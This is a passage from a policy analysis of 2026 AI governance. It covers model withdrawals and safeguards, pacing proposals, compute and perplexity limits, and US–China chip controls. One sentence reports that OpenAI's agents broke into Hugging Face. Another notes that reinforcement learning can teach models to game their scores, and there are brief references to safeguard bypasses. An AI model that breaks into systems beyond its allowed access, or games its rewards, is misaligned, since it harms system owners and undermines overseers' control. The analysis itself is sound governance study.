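The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects dangerous requests. The classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts customers' harmless coding work more often.

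Anthropic also announced that it would give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and that its engineers would help test them. The company committed to reporting serious bypasses and misuse, working towards a voluntary industry standard, and providing "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of these commitments extended work the two sides had been doing for nearly two years.

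In its account, Anthropic mentions no payment from the government, but it promised the government computing time and staff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the talks as two weeks of work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

The government had the stronger bargaining position because it could wait, while Anthropic lost customers each day without a deal. Anthropic could have sued, perhaps relying on the compensation law described earlier, but a court case would probably have lasted longer than the model's lead. At first, Anthropic also didn't know why it had received the order, so it couldn't tell which concession would end it.

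Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for such bypasses. A bypass would score higher if it let attackers do more than existing tools allow, worked for many kinds of attack, took little skill to use, and was easy to find. One that only reproduced what Haiku 4.5 could do would score low on the first criterion. If the government adopted the scale, it and the companies would know in advance which discoveries justified withdrawing a model. The government has no obligation to do so and may prefer to keep its discretion.

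An order against one company also helps that company's competitors. Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new model. As Just Security notes, it wasn't clear why the government had singled Anthropic out, and some people suspected a connection with the Department of War's decision in February to designate the company a supply chain risk. A company that fears more such orders has reason to keep officials informed even if no law requires it. Anthropic may therefore have made its commitments partly to protect itself from another order.

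### A request to stop cryptography research

In late November and early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA) called for the move to newer methods to be sped up immediately, and eight technology companies brought their own moves forward to the first half of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), a Chinese report built around an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

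The NSA also asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' public response, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), announced no pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

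It is hard to prove that you have given up a line of research. In this case, the companies' general-purpose models would also keep getting better at mathematics, even if no one asked them about codes.

A pause would also delay defensive work. Altman pointed out in the interview that researchers designing a secure new method have to look for attacks on it, and that those attacks may well work on the old methods too. He still thought it reasonable for the government to decide who sees what, and in what order. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

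How much the NSA would gain from a pause depends on how soon others would find the same weaknesses. Suppose the main users of the old methods need a year to replace them. If a hostile government would need three years to find the weaknesses on its own but could learn them from a leak next month, secrecy and a pause would help a lot. If it would find them in three months anyway, a pause would mostly delay the people building the replacement. Altman expects many models around the world to become very good at mathematics, which suggests that early discovery is more likely.

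### Three offers from inside the industry

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for the leading developers. The law would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

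At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way for people to keep control while AI continues to improve.

| Proposal | What developers would give up | What they gain if rivals are bound too | Who would check |
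| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff letter | Nothing yet | A practical way to slow down together later | Not settled, since the tools don't exist yet |
| Amodei's law | 60 to 90 days of a new model's help with research, and the freedom to train without oversight | Nobody loses ground by waiting | Outside testers, evaluators inside the companies, and a government that could block risky training |
| OpenAI's ceilings | Models above the agreed level, until safeguards are ready | Cautious developers don't fall behind | Not named |

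The people who signed the staff letter own neither the chips nor the models, so they had little of their own to surrender apart from any value their shares might lose in a slowdown. Their request was still useful, because a company that can't check on its rivals has no good reason to believe their promises to slow down.

The more a new model improves on the old one, the more Amodei's wait would delay its developer. Suppose a company would need 180 days to build the next model with the new model's help, and would work half as fast with the old one. During a 90-day wait, the company would do 45 days' worth of work, so the next model would arrive 45 days late. If the old model is 80% as useful as the new one, the delay is only 18 days. The rule would therefore slow developers most after a large jump in capability, which is also when testers would most want the time.

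A company that waited 45 days per generation would be half a year behind after four generations if it waited alone, but it would keep its place if its rivals waited too. For the same reason, paying two rivals to idle their data centres together can cost less than paying one to stop alone. But an American law would bind only developers under US jurisdiction, and someone would have to check that the new model wasn't already doing research during the wait. An evaluator would need access to the company's internal systems to see which model was writing its code.

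OpenAI's proposal has the largest gaps. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first ceiling should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than let humanity lose control of its future. If they mean it, OpenAI is in a trust dilemma, where holding back together is the best result, and reassurance that its rivals would hold back would be enough for it to do the same. But a company that hoped to race while others held back would also have reason to write this.

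OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and published previously private measurements of its progress. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the measurements give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Such steps are better evidence of a company's intentions than an essay, though neither would stop OpenAI from racing later.

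### Why a fixed FLOP cap wears out

The usual unit for a ceiling has been the number of operations used in training, and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, starts at 10²⁶. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Their paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combines the results of many tests into a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. Epoch AI, where some of the team work, compares such scores with each model's training compute to separate the gains due to more compute from those due to better software.

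At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations next year will achieve what would take 6 × 10²⁶ today. To keep capability constant, a cap that starts at *C* must fall to *C*/6^*t* after *t* years, halving about every four and a half months. The last column of the table below assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Years from now | What a fixed cap of 10²⁶ allows, in today's terms | Cap that holds capability still | H100s needed to reach the shrinking cap in 90 days |
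| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

The last column matters most for checking compliance. A site with 32,000 H100s needs a large building and a lot of power, whereas 150 would fit in an ordinary server room. If the cap shrinks as it should, inspectors will have to find smaller and smaller sites, and many more businesses will own enough chips to break the rule.

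The sixfold figure could be too high or too low. Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If many techniques are like this, a falling cap would deprive developers of some of the gains, so it would not need to fall sixfold every year. But progress could also speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued.

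The parties to an agreement would have reason to dispute the rate. If they settled on threefold a year instead of sixfold, the cap after two years would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, four times as high as the one in the table. The developers know best how fast their algorithms are improving, and they would have good reason to understate it. Leaving the rate open and renegotiating the cap every year wouldn't prevent disputes, because the parties would have to agree to a further reduction each time.

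Compute caps at current levels already miss important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out that this total covers later stages of training as well as the first, and called the news very bad for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A commenter replied that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have used more, since the statement covered only "most" of the models.

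According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish made the same disclosure and said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left one serious incident outside regulation. In that incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, that tenfold reduction offsets about fifteen months of progress.

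A cap on training also does not cover improvements made afterwards. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of training would become less effective as companies improved their models by letting them reason for longer when answering.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki suggested measuring the result of training instead of the computation that went into it. The first and usually largest stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

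loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*, and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a passage has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had split its probability evenly among four tokens each time. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019. From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured the score on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

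Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict (or equivalently, to compress) a huge amount of text, and that later techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also remained informative while many standard tests have become obsolete. The great advantage of limiting perplexity rather than FLOPs is that developers can't get around the limit with better pretraining algorithms. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a sixth of the computation, the limit on loss doesn't change.

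### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most important weakness of loss as a measure of capability is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Lorica reports a score of 149 for o3, another OpenAI model with roughly the same loss.

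OpenAI's history shows this weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's loss, they could still have built nearly everything OpenAI released up to late 2025 except the larger GPT-4.5. The limit would have had more effect after that, because pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

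Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous path. Reinforcement learning trains a model to get high scores, and the model can learn to get them in ways its developers didn't want. Developers could also invent better training methods while the limit was in place and use them all as soon as it was raised. That would turn gradual progress into a sudden jump, and Powell's work on commitment problems suggests that sudden shifts in power are harder to bargain over than gradual ones.

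Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Each developer tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at one may not mean the same as 0.8 at another. Even on the same text, the result depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If a passage has a total loss of 240, a model that splits it into 300 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, while one that splits it into 250 has 0.96. That difference of 0.16 is most of the gap in loss between GPT-3.5 and the models that began solving open mathematical problems. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

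A common test text would help too, but under a ceiling a company would want its model to look worse than it is, so that it could keep training. The usual worry with tests is that companies will train on the answers to look better. Here a company could instead submit an earlier version of the model, or argue for a text on which its model happened to do badly. An outside checker would need to run the actual pretrained model, before the later stages of training, on a text that the company hadn't chosen.

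Kaplan's post proposes evaluators working inside the companies, whereas The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside checker. The two companies are closer on what to measure than the argument suggests, because Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as based on "loss and other measurements". Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who also thinks perplexity is a natural quantity to limit. A rule could both limit loss and require tests of finished models, so that a developer couldn't escape it just by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Lorica would also track how much of model development AI is doing, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

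Even if the parties could measure loss perfectly, they would be unsure which capabilities a limit on it would rule out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Two companies could therefore agree on a ceiling of 0.70 without knowing whether the models just above it were dangerous.

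### Would the limits protect the companies that proposed them?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $100 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. Companies that help write a rule can also shape it around what they already do.

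The charge best fits the compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, which have fixed costs and would be hardest on a small developer trying to reach the frontier. It fits the wait less well, because the wait mainly affects whoever has just built a much stronger model and gives everyone behind it two or three months to catch up. It also doesn't fit Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ well. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. The proposal also covers only large developers, so it would not apply to most new entrants.

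Amodei's motives don't settle whether the rules are good, because a rule can benefit a leading company and also make everyone safer. If these rules do both, we should still ask whether less burdensome ones would make people as safe. Exempting small developers until they approach the frontier would address much of the complaint.

Companies that agreed on limits among themselves could also break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled that year. An agreement not to train models beyond a certain level would also be an agreement between rivals to slow research, and it might be illegal even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on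 competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, because the law doesn't allow competitors to decide for themselves that competition is dangerous.

The companies have several ways to reduce the antitrust risk. They can jointly ask Congress for a law, because the courts have long protected such requests as political activity, and they could obey a law like the one Amodei wants without any private agreement. They can ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they carry it out. The Defense Production Act also lets companies make certain voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Mowshowitz reports that Altman has suggested discussing perplexity as part of the standards that developers promised to set under the White House Accords, but an accord can't suspend antitrust law by itself.

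Kaplan says that under Pachocki's plan, each developer would adopt the limits individually. That is legally safer than a signed agreement, because a company may generally decide on its own to stop training. But a company that stops whether or not its rivals do risks falling behind. If it instead promises to stop only if they do, it comes close to the kind of agreement that antitrust law restricts.

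## The United States and China: chip licences, threats and talks

An American law on pacing would not bind Chinese developers. To slow them down, the US government needs to offer China an incentive or threaten it with a penalty. The obvious candidate is access to American AI chips, which US export rules have restricted since October 2022. In 2025 and 2026 the US government licensed sales of some of those chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue, tightened its other controls, and talked to China about AI at three summits.

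### Licences for a share of the revenue

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened version of its leading chips, to stay within the limits on exports to China. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for it anyway, which stopped the sales. That August the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume selling such chips if they gave the US Treasury 15% of the revenue. Trump had first asked for 20% but lowered this after negotiating with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as Bauerle Danzman (2026) recounts in *A Strategy of Extraction*. In December the administration also allowed sales of the H200, for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance by the measure used in US export rules.

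In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, turned the December decision into a rule. BIS began to judge each licence application for chips of the H200's class separately, instead of presuming it would refuse. For any given chip, an exporter may send China at most half the amount it supplies to American customers, and must show that the exports won't delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export to confirm they are no more powerful than the exporter declared.

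The cap limits what Nvidia may sell, but China promised nothing in return for the licences, so it remains free to add as much compute as it can make, rent or smuggle.

Nvidia sold very few H20s under the first deal. It reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, after telling investors that they might reach $2–5 billion. At around $12,000 each, that is roughly 4,000 chips, and the Treasury's 15% would come to $7.5 million. H200 sales also started slowly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had recently testified that no H200 sale was final and that China's own policy was an obstacle, according to a May 2026 commentary in The Washington Times. That month the Commerce Department approved sales to ten leading Chinese technology companies, according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. It is unclear how many chips those companies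 have received since then.

The charge may also be illegal. The US Constitution forbids any tax on goods exported from a state. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it was based on the value of their cargo and not on how much they used the harbour. A charge based on a percentage of revenue looks much the same. The 2018 export control law also forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The government could reply that Nvidia agreed to pay, or that chips sent straight from a factory in Taiwan to China are not exported from an American state.

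For the H200, the administration used an import tariff, which is legally safer because the Constitution allows taxes on imports but not on exports. The chips have to enter the United States for laboratory tests, and in January 2026 Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips as they enter. A court might still decide that a tariff on chips that are about to leave again is really an export tax, but somebody would have to sue first. Nvidia has the clearest right to sue, but it may be reluctant to because it wanted the licences.

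### What the percentages reveal

Nvidia agreed the 15% and 25% figures with the US government, and Beijing took no part, so they don't measure the chips' strategic value. If an H200 cost Nvidia $10,000 to make and sold for $30,000 in China, the government would take $7,500 at the 25% rate and Nvidia would keep a profit of $12,500. Nvidia would therefore have paid considerably more to avoid losing the sale.

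Under Nash's rule, which splits the gains from a deal equally, a 25% charge is consistent with the government thinking either that the exports help the United States or that they harm it. If the government thinks each exported chip does *h* dollars of harm, and Nvidia would not otherwise have made the chip, the equal split is a charge of (20,000 + *h*)/2. A charge of $7,500 then implies that *h* is −5,000, meaning that the government thinks each export benefits the United States by $5,000, not counting the charge. If Nvidia could instead have sold the same chip to another customer for $20,000, it gains only $10,000 from selling to China. The equal split is then (10,000 + *h*)/2, and a $7,500 charge implies that the government thinks each export does $5,000 of harm.

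A flat percentage also makes the charge on the hundred-thousandth chip the same as on the first, although a thousand chips can't train a leading model and a hundred thousand might. Export-banned B300 servers sell in China for five to six times the American price, which is a better guide to what Chinese companies would pay for the best chips. But that price includes a premium for the smugglers' risk, and it measures commercial demand, not what the chips would add to China's power.

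Bauerle Danzman makes a broader complaint, that the administration is auctioning access without deciding whether it wants China to have the chips. She also argues that formal national security rules are hard to trade away in talks, and that the administration has kept its freedom to make deals by weakening the agencies that write and enforce such rules. This has one advantage for a future AI agreement, because a president can offer Beijing the removal of a control that he can easily lift. But he can reimpose it just as easily, which makes the offer less valuable. And once Washington has sold access, it can't offer the same access in exchange for Chinese restraint.

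### Why Beijing discouraged purchases

The Chinese government was less keen on the chips than Chinese companies were. At the end of July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "back doors" in the H20, and mentioned calls in the US Congress for exported chips to carry location tracking. Over the following weeks Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September the regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Lutnick had made this resistance more likely by saying on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

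The government also wanted customers for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. When an order goes to Nvidia, they lose the sale and the experience they would have gained from filling it. *Back to the Future*, an analysis of the H20 decision by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, says the American hope of keeping China dependent on American technology conflicts with China's drive for self-reliance.

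Refusing the H20 may also have helped China bargain, since a buyer that seems not to need the goods usually gets a better offer. Four months after Chinese officials began to discourage H20 purchases, Washington offered the much more powerful H200, though the timing doesn't prove that one caused the other.

The dispute over tracking will matter for any agreement that has to keep count of chips, because a chip that reports its location would be easier to monitor. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a paper from the conservative think tank American Compass, recommends making such tracking compulsory and banning all sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Chinese regulators saw the prospect of tracking as a reason not to buy. If Washington offered chips as a reward for signing an agreement and insisted on tracking them, Beijing might value them at much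 less than the market price.

### Threatening to cut China off

The United States could also threaten to restrict China's access to chips. In October 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies had called for slower development, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal under which both countries slow down. For chips, throttling would mean sharply reducing what China can buy or rent.

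The argument is easier to follow with numbers, which are invented here.

| Outcome | Value to China |
| --- | --- |
| A deal that fixes China in second place | 15 |
| A race with American chips cut off | 20 |
| A deal under which both countries slow down on equal terms | 30 |
| A race with today's access to chips | 35 |

While China keeps its access to chips, it turns down both deals because racing is worth 35. If it expects to lose that access, racing is worth only 20, so it accepts equal terms but still refuses second place. The threat can therefore make an equal deal acceptable, but not one that offers China less than it would get by racing on its own chips.

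China would have to believe that Washington will cut it off if it refuses but not if it agrees. Signs that the United States is eager to restrict China make the threat more convincing, but they may also lead Beijing to expect restrictions whatever it signs. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who already think that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI want to contain China.

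Washington could make its promise more believable by handing over the reward gradually, as in Spaniel's model of rewarding a country for not building weapons. Sold chips are poorly suited to this because they keep working for years after deliveries stop. Rented computing time is better because the owner of a data centre can close a customer's account the same day. The United States could license such rentals month by month for as long as China kept to the agreement, but China would be wary of relying on computing time that could be cut off so quickly.

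Until recently, Washington had little control over rentals, so a Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced American chip could often rent one in a data centre in another country. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop this, and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed it. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that the chips will end up in China.

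A threat to cut off supply is weak if the buyer can get the goods elsewhere. Later in November the Commerce Department put export restrictions on seven Southeast Asian organisations, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Such restrictions strengthen the threat of a cutoff, even if their main aim is to enforce existing law.

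China can make threats too. It produces most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which are used in cars, weapons and many other machines. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China has already withheld shipments of magnets and critical minerals. If the United States would lose more from China withholding magnets in retaliation than it would gain from cutting off China's chips, it wouldn't carry out its threat, and China could safely ignore it.

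The two governments have already traded threats of this kind. In autumn 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies, and China announced broad controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and each side then suspended its new measure for a year. Neither gave up any compute, but the exchange showed that they can agree to suspend restrictions when each side's restriction hurts the other.

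### Does pressure speed up self-reliance?

American supporters of strict controls want to keep them at least until China signs an agreement. Their best argument is that nobody can take back a chip after delivery, so allowing sales earlier would give up American leverage before the talks began. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes another argument, which comes from Anthropic and others who want tight controls. They argue that if AI is about to start building better AI without human help, the United States can risk slowing down only if something also slows China.

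Their opponents, who included Huang, reply that controls push China to make its own chips, when American sales could keep it dependent on American ones. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, likewise argues that tighter controls strengthen the incentives that drive China's AI effort. Rhodium Group estimates the American lead in compute under a looser and a tighter policy. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud companies. Under the tighter one, the United States enforces limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the compute installed in the United States in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use.

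| US policy | China's chip factories expand slowly | China's chip factories expand quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looser access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Assuming the American total is the same in every case, tighter controls would reduce China's compute by about 70% if its factories expand slowly, but by only 40% if they expand quickly. The strength of the threat therefore depends on how quickly Chinese factories are expanding. The Chinese government knows more about their progress than the American government does, and has reason to exaggerate it, because the threat is weaker against a country that seems close to making all its own chips.

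If the argument about self-reliance is right, and Chinese factories would expand slowly under a looser policy and quickly under a tighter one, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy in the table. The tighter policy would then give up the revenue and much of the United States' future leverage without increasing its lead. But China discouraged purchases in 2025 while Washington was loosening its policy, which suggests that China would have supported its own chipmakers in any case.

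Rhodium Group estimates that tighter controls would raise the American lead in 2027 from six times to twelve, because China could not build enough new factories by then to make up the loss. A threat to cut off chips would therefore be strongest over the next year or two and might be much weaker by 2030. This gives the United States a reason to negotiate soon rather than keep its controls in place and wait for better terms.

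Goldstein and Salib disagree most with supporters of strict controls about what should happen to the controls after China signs an agreement. If the controls stay, China would be accepting second place, which Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. If they all end at once, the United States would have nothing left to withhold if China cheated. Lifting them in small stages as inspectors confirm that China is complying, like the tranches in a disarmament game, would avoid both problems.

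### The threat of sabotage

A country that has fallen behind in AI can threaten to damage the leader's data centres, even if it supplies no chips that it could withhold. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat already exists, and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain control over the others through superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. These rivals might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

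The threat of sabotage makes the leader's outside option worse, just as throttling makes the follower's worse. If a race is worth 50 to the United States and sabotage would destroy 30 of that, a 50% chance of sabotage reduces the race's expected value to 35. Both countries then have more to gain from a deal than before the threats. They also have more to lose if the talks fail, since a country that has made such a threat may feel it has to carry it out.

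Sabotage is harder to use as a deterrent than nuclear weapons. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a bid for superintelligence may look like ordinary research until a late stage. A rival that acts too early risks a war over a project that might have failed, while one that waits too long may act after the developers have copied the model elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres away from cities, and giving rivals more information about how the computers are being used. Plan A, a proposed US–China deal, would deliberately make data centres vulnerable.

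Experts also disagree about whether a state would risk preventive conflict. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues, who think such conflict is likely, at one extreme and other researchers at the opposite one. The disagreement matters for throttling too, because a sudden cut in China's chips that doubled the American lead within a year would be the kind of rapid shift in power that, in Powell's analysis, gives the weaker side a reason to act before it is too late. An American attempt to press China into a deal could therefore provoke an attack instead.

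### How a leader could reassure its rival

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reduce that fear while keeping its lead. They define "trampling" as using an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to trample anyone even if it would be easy. They leave aside the options of keeping the two countries' AI roughly equal or never building superintelligence.

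A rival doesn't need to be certain of American goodwill to hold off from attacking. Suppose it would attack if it saw more than a 30% chance of being overpowered. It thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give any country an overwhelming advantage, an 80% chance that the United States would be the country to get it, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. Multiplying the three gives 32%, so the rival attacks. If the United States can lower the chance of American aggression to 70% in the rival's eyes, the product is 28% and the rival holds off. But if the rival were sure that AI could give such an advantage and that the United States would get it, the United States would have to lower that chance to 30% or less, which would be much harder. This is why Patell and Guest think restraint could work in realistic conditions but would be very difficult if everyone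 knew that the United States was about to gain an overwhelming advantage. Reassurance may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

One way for a government to reassure a rival is to make a promise that it would suffer for breaking. A president could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example, and would lose face by going back on it. Patell and Guest see problems with this. The temptation to break the promise grows with a country's power. If an aggressive government would gain 1,000 from violating a rival's sovereignty and lose 50 from breaking its word, it would make the promise, wait for its chance and break it. American voters might not even punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it.

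The second problem is that policy can change, either under the same government or after an election. In less than two years, for example, the United States stopped H20 chip sales, allowed them for a fee, offered the H200 and then restricted rentals. Even a Chinese official who fully believed the current president's assurances would have to guess what the next president would want.

Actions that remove the option of trampling a rival's sovereignty would be more convincing than promises, because they would not depend on who was in office. Patell and Guest call these "foreclosure guarantees". For the nearer term, they suggest measures such as writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave, using hardware to keep models from having certain capabilities, and changing the rules on who may authorise the use of models in war. They also consider more speculative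 mechanisms, such as placing something of value in escrow. A rival would need to be able to check most of these measures for itself, which would be hard with a secret military model.

Some Americans would object that their country owes its adversaries no such concessions. Patell and Guest answer that the concessions are meant to spare the United States a war that would be extremely damaging even if the country won. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace stable rather than to maximize its chance of winning.

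Selling or renting chips to China could also reassure it by reducing the American lead. Rhodium Group estimates that in 2030 China would have a fifth to a third as much compute as the United States under a looser policy, and as little as a seventeenth under tight controls. With more compute, China would have less to fear from American intentions. But it would also have a better alternative to a deal, which would reduce the leverage that Goldstein and Salib want to use.

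### What the 2026 summits agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. None of the meetings produced an announced limit on chips, data centres or training runs.

Neither government had officially announced a concrete agreement when Trump left Beijing in May, according to a commentary by the technology think tank ITIF, *Trump Should Judge Every Deal With China by One Question* (2026). The two sides did set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Investment would help identify non-strategic, non-sensitive areas where Chinese companies could invest in the United States without a security review, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those areas would seem to exclude advanced AI.

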